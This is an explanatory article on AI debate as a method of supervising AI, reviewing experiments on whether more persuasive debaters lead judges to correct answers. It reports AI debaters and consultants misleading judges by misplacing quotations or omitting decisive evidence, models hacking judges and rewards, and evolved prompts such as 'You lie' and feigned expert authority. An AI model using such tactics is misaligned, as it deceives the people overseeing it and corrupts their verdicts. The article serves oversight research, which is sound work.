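# Persuasiveness and correctness in AI debate on questions without an answer key

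## AI debate and the kinds of question it is used on

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Debaters are rewarded for winning, so the method is reliable only to the extent that the winning answer tends to be correct. This seems to be the case for questions about short stories that the judge has not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges of such questions became more accurate as debaters became better at winning. Those questions have an answer key, which researchers hide from the judge and use to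 score the verdicts, but many of the questions people would most want help with do not.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of rising difficulty. In the easiest, a person can do the task, and the model only has to imitate them. In harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognize success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In the hardest, the person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because any flaw is too subtle to spot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that human feedback in this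 last case trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of asking a model to propose molecules that might treat a new disease. The model might do this better than any human, but the list is of little use to people who don't know whether to trust it.

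Debate is meant to close the gap by giving a second, equally capable model a reason to find the flaw. Irving told Quanta Magazine that the idea grew out of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into easier ones: successive arguments break a large question into parts that someone can judge. Under the 2018 rules, both models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. The models choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so researchers can see which side wins.

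### One debate, turn by turn

Khan and colleagues published a transcript of a debate about a story in which a character named Eddie hunts for uranium. The two AI debaters have read the story, but the human judge has not. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. Debater A must argue for the correct answer, that they went prospecting, found no radioactivity and ate lunch. Debater B must argue that Eddie taught her all about isotopes on the way. In each of three rounds, the debaters write up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word.

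In the first round, A quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and then suggesting that they eat their sandwiches and go home. B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists put materials into an atomic pile to make them radioactive, and says that this happened on the hike. In the second round, A replies that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B answers with more of Eddie's physics and calls the hike an educational journey. In the third round, A repeats the timeline, while B now argues instead that Teena is learning throughout the story and that the timing hardly matters. The judge puts 85% on A, explaining that the isotope conversation seems to have happened at dinner.

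B did not need to invent Eddie's lesson. The falsehood lay in where B placed it, and the judge had no way to look that up. It came out because A had a motive to expose it and a line from the story to do it with.

Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison protocol called consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. The judge still sees two possible answers but talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct one only half the time. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, to keep the amount of argument equal, and the judge may ask questions. Another transcript from Khan and colleagues shows how this can fail. The question is why nobody in a town knows who Haron Gorka is. He is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant has to argue that he is using a false name. The consultant quotes the post office worker and the police, none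 of whom have heard of him. The judge asks whether he might be an interstellar visitor with an alias. The consultant says that nothing supports this and never mentions a line in the story about "visiting every habitable star system", which an opponent would have had every reason to quote. The judge ends up 55% confident in the false name.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy, in which a single untrustworthy expert tries to win a person's approval, as a worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use is similar, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Judges in both story experiments did better with debate than with consultancy, but the comparison may overstate debate's advantage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal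 argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so they let the model argue for its own answer.

### The premise, and what it asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one path through the possible arguments, but a strong opponent chose which point to challenge at each step. A liar therefore has to be ready to defend every point, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, where neither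 debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They back this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a judge who can quickly answer yes or no to simple statements. If one model proposes an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it, the judge can handle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which reads "there is an x that H accepts". Add an opponent who may raise any objection y, and the form becomes

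∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or "there is an x that H accepts whatever the objection". Every further turn adds another such layer. If the number of turns may grow in step with some fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, meaning those a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one of them. An amateur can judge such a debate, because the two sides simply play the game out and the amateur counts the score.

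Irving and colleagues note that the judge in this proof has limited powers but never makes a mistake. For that assumption to hold for human judges, they must be able to settle the last disputed step correctly, even when it contains concepts they have never met. They must also let an argument change what they already believe, which people are bad at, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. If a debater makes one stirring point and one misleading one, the judge has to penalize the misleading one. Judging is harder still when the evidence is convincing only as the sum of many weak considerations, because a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues leave all of these questions to experiment. They accept debaters who admit that a question is too hard, and they regard successful lies as the potential disaster. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI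 Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding danger in training as judge hacking, in which advanced systems learn to exploit a judge's beliefs and biases.

### Four kinds of question

Because the premise is about lies, it assumes that some answers are false. Kovařík and Carey (2019) make this assumption explicit in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Their mathematical model of debate includes a function, τ, that measures how far an answer deviates from the truth, and they define a debate's error as the deviation of the winning answer. They observe that the most convincing answer to a system of algebraic equations is always the most accurate one, but that a compelling lie may win a debate over which of two immigration policies to choose. The model does not specify where τ comes from, and its source differs greatly between questions.

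The question about Teena has its **answer recorded in a text**. The correct answer is the one the story supports, and anyone with time to read the story can check it. Khan and colleagues used only questions for which every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the same answer and rated the question unambiguous. Because the stories are fiction, the judge starts with almost no opinion about the answer.

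A **disputed fact** also has a correct answer, but people disagree about what it is and often care. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates on statements about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. "Correct" here means true of the world, but in practice it means consistent with the scientific literature, because experts had labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. Specialists can check such a claim, and a layperson could follow their reasoning with effort, but someone who distrusts the specialists may reject the answer key.

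The correct answer to a policy question, such as which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, depends partly on forecasts and partly on value judgments. Economists can examine forecasts about, say, wages or public spending beforehand and compare them with events afterwards. They cannot check judgments about how much different people's gains and losses should count, so two people who agree on every forecast may still prefer different policies.

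Debate is also used on **value questions**, which are moral or opinion questions with no agreed external standard for the answer, such as whether a person may break the law to keep a promise. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions, including conflicts between obeying the law and keeping a promise. Philosophers have not settled whether the "correct" answer is the one the judge would reach on reflection, the one most people would accept, or the one that is morally true, if any is. Nobody can check the verdict in a way that all sides would accept. The debaters also have no hidden passage to draw on, so they are no longer informed experts facing an uninformed judge. Because there is no false answer to defend, a debater can lie only by arguing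 for something it does not believe.

These kinds of question overlap. Where to eat tonight is a matter of taste, yet Kovařík and Carey can define τ for it as how dissatisfied the diner would be at each restaurant, which the diner can check by eating there. A subjective question can therefore have an answer key. The opinion questions in the 2025 experiment also include whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, which is at least partly a forecast that events could settle.

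### When winning and being right come apart

A debater's persuasiveness is how often it wins the judge's verdict. Khan and colleagues calculate the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, then swap the sides and average the results, since some answers are easier to defend than others. This doesn't require an answer key, but measuring judge accuracy does, because accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key. Developers can therefore train for persuasiveness on any question, but they can check whether accuracy has also risen only on questions with a key. Decoupling means that persuasiveness rises while the correctness of the verdicts or of the claims stays flat or falls.

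Verdicts and claims need separate scores, because either can be right without the other. The judge of the Teena debate reached the correct verdict although B made a false claim about the hike. In the Gorka consultancy, the townspeople really had not heard of the man, and a fact-checker could pass every quotation in the transcript, but an omission misled the judge into leaning toward the wrong answer.

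Policy questions have no answer key, but the factual claims made in arguing them can be checked. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. They measured persuasion by how far people's agreement with a political statement moved, and no position on that scale counted as correct. They also rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made. Each model argued without an opponent, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate. But measuring both persuasion and the accuracy of claims would also work on a debate, and it can reveal whether the two diverge even when nobody can say which verdict was right, though accurate claims would not show that the debate ended in a good decision.

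Debate is most useful on questions where results are hardest to check against reference answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list open-ended research and subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but they ran their experiments on mathematics, where they could check solutions against reference answers. When they trained a model without an opponent to satisfy an AI judge, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. Accuracy held up when the model had an opponent. They could detect the decline only because they had kept the reference answers for measurement. Without such answers, a developer cannot easily tell when training has started making a model's answers worse.

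Other researchers have also used questions whose answers can be checked. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles, and they call transfer to fuzzier domains a hypothesis that needs further work. Even the experiments on contested COVID-19 claims relied on expert labels. Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 for tests on moral questions where the judge is biased, but when Carro and colleagues studied subjective questions in 2025, they had to give up measuring judge accuracy. Bowman proposed training judges extensively in domains where someone can check the answers, then moving them to harder and less familiar ones, but he called it "a big open question" whether their skill would transfer.

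## Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in reading comprehension

In experiments run in the winter of 2023–24, with models far weaker than today's, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. They strengthened the debaters using only a model's rating of how convincing each argument was, then used the answer key to check the judges' verdicts. The result depends on how much better a debater is at defending right answers than wrong ones, which win rates alone do not measure.

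### Stories, debaters and a tournament

The questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset that tests understanding of long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which run to about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and mostly date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them. They chose questions that were unambiguous to readers who took their time, but that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. They kept two of the four answer options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had picked as most tempting.

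A tempting wrong answer gives the debater defending it something to quote. Developers train models like these to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a plainly false answer. A concession reveals the correct answer to the judge, so it inflates accuracy without showing whether debate helps. To discourage concessions, Khan and colleagues tuned their prompts to raise win rates rather than accuracy, because a debater that concedes whenever it has the wrong side loses those debates and lowers its win rate.

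Both debaters received the same instructions, except for which answer to defend. They were told to present their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and respond to the opponent's attack in the third. Judge models favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse, so software enforced the 150-word limit and a 70-word minimum.

Khan and colleagues created debaters of varying strength without retraining any models. They took four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude) and improved their arguments in two ways, neither of which uses the answer key. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of its next argument, with N up to 32. A scoring model without access to the story reads each version next to a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." It estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be correct,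 and the version with the highest estimate goes into the transcript. In critique-and-refinement, another model that has read the story writes up to 16 critiques of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive debaters.

Combining models and methods gave 20 debaters. They competed in a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs players of similar standing in each round. GPT-4-Turbo judged the 40 matches, each of which covered 291 questions, with the debaters swapping sides halfway.

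### What a rating can hide

If debater D₁ defends answer 1 and debater D₂ defends answer 2 on each of N questions before a judge J, D₁'s win rate is

ω₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}

The term after the sum is 1 when the judge picks answer 1 and 0 otherwise. Swapping the sides and averaging gives ω̄₁, and D₁ is the more persuasive debater if ω̄₁ is above one half.

A win rate describes only one pairing. To put all 20 debaters on a single scale, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each debater gets a number E, chosen so that the differences between numbers reproduce the observed win rates as closely as possible:

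ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A rating lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Only differences between ratings matter, so the plain version of Claude 2.1 serves as the zero point.

With the answer key, each debater can have two further ratings: Eᶜ for debates in which it defends the correct answer, and Eᴵ for debates in which it defends the incorrect one. When D₁ has the correct side against D₂, it wins with probability

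ω_C = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

Now let a debater meet a copy of itself. Both copies have the same pair of ratings, and the judge is right exactly when the copy on the correct side wins. The formula then predicts judge accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Eᶜ − Eᴵ)/400))

The overall rating cancels out, leaving only the gap between the two ratings. This gap is the debater's truth advantage, or how much more often it wins with the correct answer than with the wrong one. A gap of 0 predicts 50% accuracy (chance), a gap of 100 predicts 64%, and a gap of 200 predicts 76%.

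Four invented debaters show what this allows:

| Debater | Rating with the correct answer | Rating with the wrong answer | Gap | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| B | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |
| C | 260 | 220 | 40 | 56% |
| D | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% |

Averaged over both sides, B, C and D would each beat A on between 73% and 79% of questions, with C slightly ahead. But only D also makes the judge more accurate than A does. Replacing A with B leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, and replacing A with C lowers it, so both are cases of decoupling. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell from the ratings whether training has produced B, C or D.

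### The debaters that Khan and colleagues found

Like D, the real debaters in the tournament earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions that the tournament had not used. Judge accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the debater's overall rating. The ratings and the accuracy came from different sets of questions, so the correlation is not just a product of how the ratings were fitted. It also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, though stronger judges were more accurate with debaters of every strength.

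For the headline comparison they used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the text. A score of 76% corresponds to a 200-point difference under the rating formula.

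The human figures come from 21 paid judges, whom Khan and colleagues selected for agreement with one another and for well-written explanations, again without using the answer key. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where they could not question the debaters, setting aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. The 60% baseline comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. However, judges' accuracy with debate was between 86% and 92% in every batch that used GPT-4 debaters, and it was higher than with consultancy in each batch that included both.

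The evidence that persuasiveness raises accuracy is much weaker for human judges. The main human test used debaters of only one strength. In a smaller follow-up on 32 questions, people judged two weaker debaters, which model judges had rated 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main one. Accuracy was lower with both, as the theory predicts. But it was about equally low with each, even though their ratings were 139 points apart and the better one was only 62 points below the main debater. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. A debater that model judges rate as more persuasive may therefore not be more persuasive to people.

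### Why the gap widened

Khan and colleagues say accuracy rose because models optimized for the judge's approval become relatively better at arguing for the correct answer. This does not explain why the correct side gains more, but their analysis of the transcripts suggests that quoted evidence is the reason. Stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that matched the story, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. The judge can see which quotations are genuine, and accuracy fell when the debaters had to argue without them.

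The judges' mistakes support the same explanation. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line in the story that proved the answer or refuted the opponent. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered its opponent. The judge's own intuitions or prior beliefs contributed to only 5%. A verdict could have more than one cause. If a decisive line usually exists and weak debaters miss it, a stronger debater helps the judge by finding it. A stronger debater on the wrong side also chooses better quotations, but the story contains no decisive line for the wrong answer.

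That reasoning makes the result plausible for stories but not inevitable. Best-of-N sampling also helps the wrong side. With GPT-4-Turbo as the scoring model, scores varied more among the wrong side's 16 candidate arguments than among the right side's, so the wrong side had more bad arguments to discard. The gap still widened because the right side gained more, but the wrong side could gain more if different evidence were available.

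Some of the truth advantage that Khan and colleagues measured may also come from the debaters' training. Models trained with human feedback tend to be honest, and they may argue less forcefully for a falsehood even when they do not concede. Oversight matters most for models that lack this tendency, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are inclined to deceive.

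### Why persuasive consultants made judges worse

With a lone consultant, by contrast, consultants won more often and judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues increased N. They also attribute this to the models' training, which had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. Optimization could therefore improve arguments for incorrect answers more, and in making those arguments the models could also explore deceptive approaches.

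Part of the decline is arithmetic, however. Let c be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and w the share of incorrect ones. The consultant argues each side half the time, so its win rate W is (c + w)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. Substituting for w gives

accuracy = ½ + c − W

Once the judge believes nearly every correct consultant, c cannot rise much further, and each additional percentage point of win rate lowers accuracy by about a point. If the consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be 50%.

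In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N selection. The judge believed correct consultants 97.5% of the time and incorrect ones 67.5% of the time, so consultants won 82.5% of the time and the judge was 65% accurate. (Fleming's table gives the accuracy as 57.5%, which does not match the counts beside it.) The judge already believed almost all the correct consultants, so almost any further gain in persuasiveness would have had to come from the incorrect ones. With debate, the judge was 82.5% accurate on the same questions, compared with 40% with no help. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that debate can help even when nobody has optimized the debaters to persuade.

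Debate has no such ceiling. One copy's win is the other's loss, so two copies of a debater always split the wins equally, however good they are. The judge's general readiness to believe what it reads therefore cannot lower accuracy in the same way. Having an opponent removes this cause of decoupling, but not the one in the table of invented debaters, where a debater improves equally at arguing both sides or mostly at arguing the wrong one.

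The steep decline in accuracy under consultancy also seems to have depended on a credulous judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that the judge in the earlier experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate, accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

### Training debaters to win

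Picking the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the model. Valentine, a co-author of the 2024 experiment, thinks it reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but expects actual training to apply much more pressure. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters, again on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

They started with a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and taught it to imitate transcripts from human and GPT-4 debaters. They then trained it on debates against itself. Each time the model's turn came, it wrote two speeches instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer. The training method, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. The standard version records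 only which response was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting the target preference for one speech over the other to

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

where C₀ and C₁ are the judge's confidences after the two speeches, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ is 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 90% confident and the other 60%, the target is about 0.89, a strong push toward the first. If the confidences are 65% and 60%, it is about 0.59, and the model learns little from the pair.

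The standard GPT-4-Turbo was a credulous judge. It sided with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained, so the researchers also fine-tuned it on human verdicts until its confidence was better calibrated.

After training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debater than with the imitator, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy trended upward both on questions the imitator could answer correctly and on those it got wrong. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, the consultants' win rate rose from 36% to about half, with no clear change in judge accuracy. By the formula above, this means the judge came to believe consultants more often, by about the same amount whether they were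 correct or incorrect.

Even in debate, most of the gain in persuasiveness may have come from skills that help a debater on either side, with a smaller part from skills that help it more when it is right. Winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 270 rating points. Average accuracy in these debates was 77%, and around that level, a rise of 4 percentage points means the rating gap between the correct and incorrect sides widens by only about 40 points. The comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues decided each win by the judge's average confidence over two debates with the sides swapped.

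The trained debater seems to have learned useful skills. It quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator did. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though the data are noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its verdicts on which debaters were stronger closely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but its verdicts on consultants matched much less closely (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned quirks of one judge. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discourages shallow tactics, since an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a supported one, and that a tactic which works equally well for true and false answers should not improve accuracy. Such a tactic raises the ratings Eᶜ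 and Eᴵ together.

### Evidence from both sides, or rebuttal?

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work through rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much rebuttal contributes by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. Judges were 68% accurate with a single consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's confidence, and to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Full debate reached 77%. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing and comparing evidence for both answers, and rebuttal added at most a couple of points. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as after two-turn debates.

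Other experiments with model judges had similar results. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about code and logic problems and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less compute.

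Human judges may make more use of the debaters' replies to each other than model judges do. In a quarter of the human judges' mistakes in debates, the correct debater had not properly answered the other side, and in the debate about Teena the judge based the decision on a point about timing that one debater had raised against the other. For model judges, the link between winning and being right seems to depend less on catching lies than on one side having better evidence. If so, the link should weaken on questions where both sides can produce equally good evidence, or where neither can produce good evidence.

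### Evolving strategies, including dishonest ones

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimized the models' prompts without training the models. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Examples were "You use logical deduction to win debates", "You're god" and "You lie". In each of 20 generations, they tested the prompts against each other in debates about QuALITY stories, dropped the worse half of each family, and had a language model write new variants of the rest. As a control, they kept the worst performers in one family, inept persuasion.

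The main addition is a direct comparison between rewarding persuasion and rewarding truth. Under the persuasion objective, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates. Under the truth objective, two prompts formed a team, and the team's rating rose when the judge picked the correct answer. Everything else about the debates stayed the same. Only the truth objective needs an answer key during optimization.

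In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's persuasion rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89. That supports the earlier finding, but the deliberately inept prompts probably inflated the correlation. They added very low ratings to the range, and incoherent debaters predictably both lose and confuse the judge. The correlation could be much weaker among good debaters, who are the main concern when asking whether persuasiveness can decouple from correctness.

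Reedi and colleagues instead emphasize that their truth-optimized prompts often did better on the questions used for optimization than on new ones, whereas their persuasion-optimized prompts did about equally well on both. The largest difference, 13.94 percentage points, came from the smallest model with only three questions to learn from. With 100 questions, the differences shrank to about 3 points or less, and the truth objective did slightly better for the middle-sized model. Three questions are easy to memorize, so this mostly shows that persuasion is hard to overfit when answer keys are tiny. It is weaker evidence that persuasion is a better target than truth when a developer has plenty of answers.

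In a run with 100 questions, rationality was the strongest prompt family for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The surviving deceptive prompts told the debater to pose as the leading authority on the subject and to stress an overwhelming expert consensus. A debater can make those claims on either side of any question, so they can raise both of its ratings without widening the gap between them. The debates also had no tool for checking quotations, so the judge had little besides the opponent's word to expose an invented one. Reedi and colleagues do not report whether accuracy fell as deception took the lead, so the run shows pressure for persuasiveness to separate from accuracy, but not that the two separated. They conclude that developers should not use persuasion as the only objective.

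### Attempts outside the stories

Arnesen and colleagues' training and the evolved prompts are different ways to make debaters persuasive, but both were tested on short stories that only the debaters had read. Valentine wrote that the headline result "was only tested in QuALITY" and called for replications on other datasets. He also said he would not be surprised if debaters who knew their judge was a language model found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He would not count this heavily against debate, though, because people are harder to fool in such ways.

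Khan and colleagues had tried other tasks before they settled on the stories. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, with no hidden text, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than having a single model answer directly. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on general-knowledge questions when it heard GPT-4 debaters. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. Valentine regards these failures as weak evidence because the team spent only a few weeks on them. They also concern whether debate helps at all, not whether more persuasive debaters help more. More recent work has trained debaters on mathematics. Carro and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge raised accuracy there, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

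## What the judge can check

Judges in the story debates could not read the story, but software marked the quotations that matched it, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only those. For everything else in the transcript, the judge had only a debater's word. If the correct side wins mainly because it has better evidence, its success depends heavily on the judge being able to verify quotations, and few of the questions people argue about offer a similar check.

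### What a verified quotation shows

A match shows only that the words are in the story. They may not support the debater's conclusion, or they may occur somewhere other than where the debater puts them, as with the misplaced physics lesson in the debate about Teena. Michael and colleagues gave their judges a panel listing the quotations in story order, which makes misplaced ones easier to catch. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

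To see what the tool contributes, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of the protocol, with GPT-4-Turbo both arguing and judging. Debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both, as in the main experiment. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. So adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because they are more natural for people to read.

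This is some evidence against the view that judges learn from argument, though it may hold only for questions that a line of text can settle. In a debate about whether to raise a tax, a judge who saw only quotations would get true sentences from both sides but no explanation of how they bear on the decision.

Khan and colleagues say their result is limited by its dependence on quotations. Without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. The opponent could object, but the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. Khan and colleagues therefore expect useful debates to rest on evidence the debaters don't control, such as trusted sources, simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They leave open whether this would work when the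 evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. Strong models may also make correct claims that they can't support with a citation.

### Early results with and without the text

The first attempts at debate on these stories failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers and paid them a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. Each argument came with up to three snippets from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to pick an answer, with the whole story available. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the story, snippets and arguments. The snippets raised accuracy, but adding the arguments had no clear further effect.

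Parrish and colleagues wondered whether the arguments had failed because they did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

Michael and colleagues got a positive result a year later, after changing several things at once. They hid the story completely, recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were shorter and used less quoted text. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two protocols.

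In the human sessions, judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skill should make mistakes from hidden evidence more common and mistakes from missed arguments or evidence rarer, which fits what Khan and colleagues later found with models.

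Between 2022 and 2023, the judge lost access to the story, but the debaters' skill and the format also changed, so we cannot tell from the early experiments which of these changes made debate begin to work. Elasky and colleagues partly credit the judge's loss of access. They attribute some of the gain in hidden-passage debates to debaters fetching evidence that the judge lacks, not to better checking.

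### When the judge sees what the debaters see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, with debates on nine sets of questions, though its models are now well out of date. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters, whose only advantage was that they were usually stronger models.

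When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with a debate than alone. But every judge did better still when it read the article, so debate was a poor substitute for reading the source when a judge could do that.

Without a hidden article, the results were mixed. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately after a debate than when it answered directly. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger expert to learn from. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did worse. On the image questions, debate made no clear difference.

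Kenton and colleagues also rated debaters of different strengths, as Khan and colleagues had done. Arguing for the truth was often an advantage on both kinds of task, but that advantage grew with the debaters' persuasiveness only on tasks with a hidden article. The debaters were closer together on the other text questions, in both rating and the accuracy they produced, so a weak trend would have been hard to see there. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the link found in the story debates depends on the judge needing information that only the debaters have.

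Debate can help judges who lack information even when the debaters have no hidden document to draw on. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before people with no expertise in them. The debaters used only what the model had learned in training. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when they heard a single consultant instead. With AI judges the results were mixed again: accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall could be due to chance. Those models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

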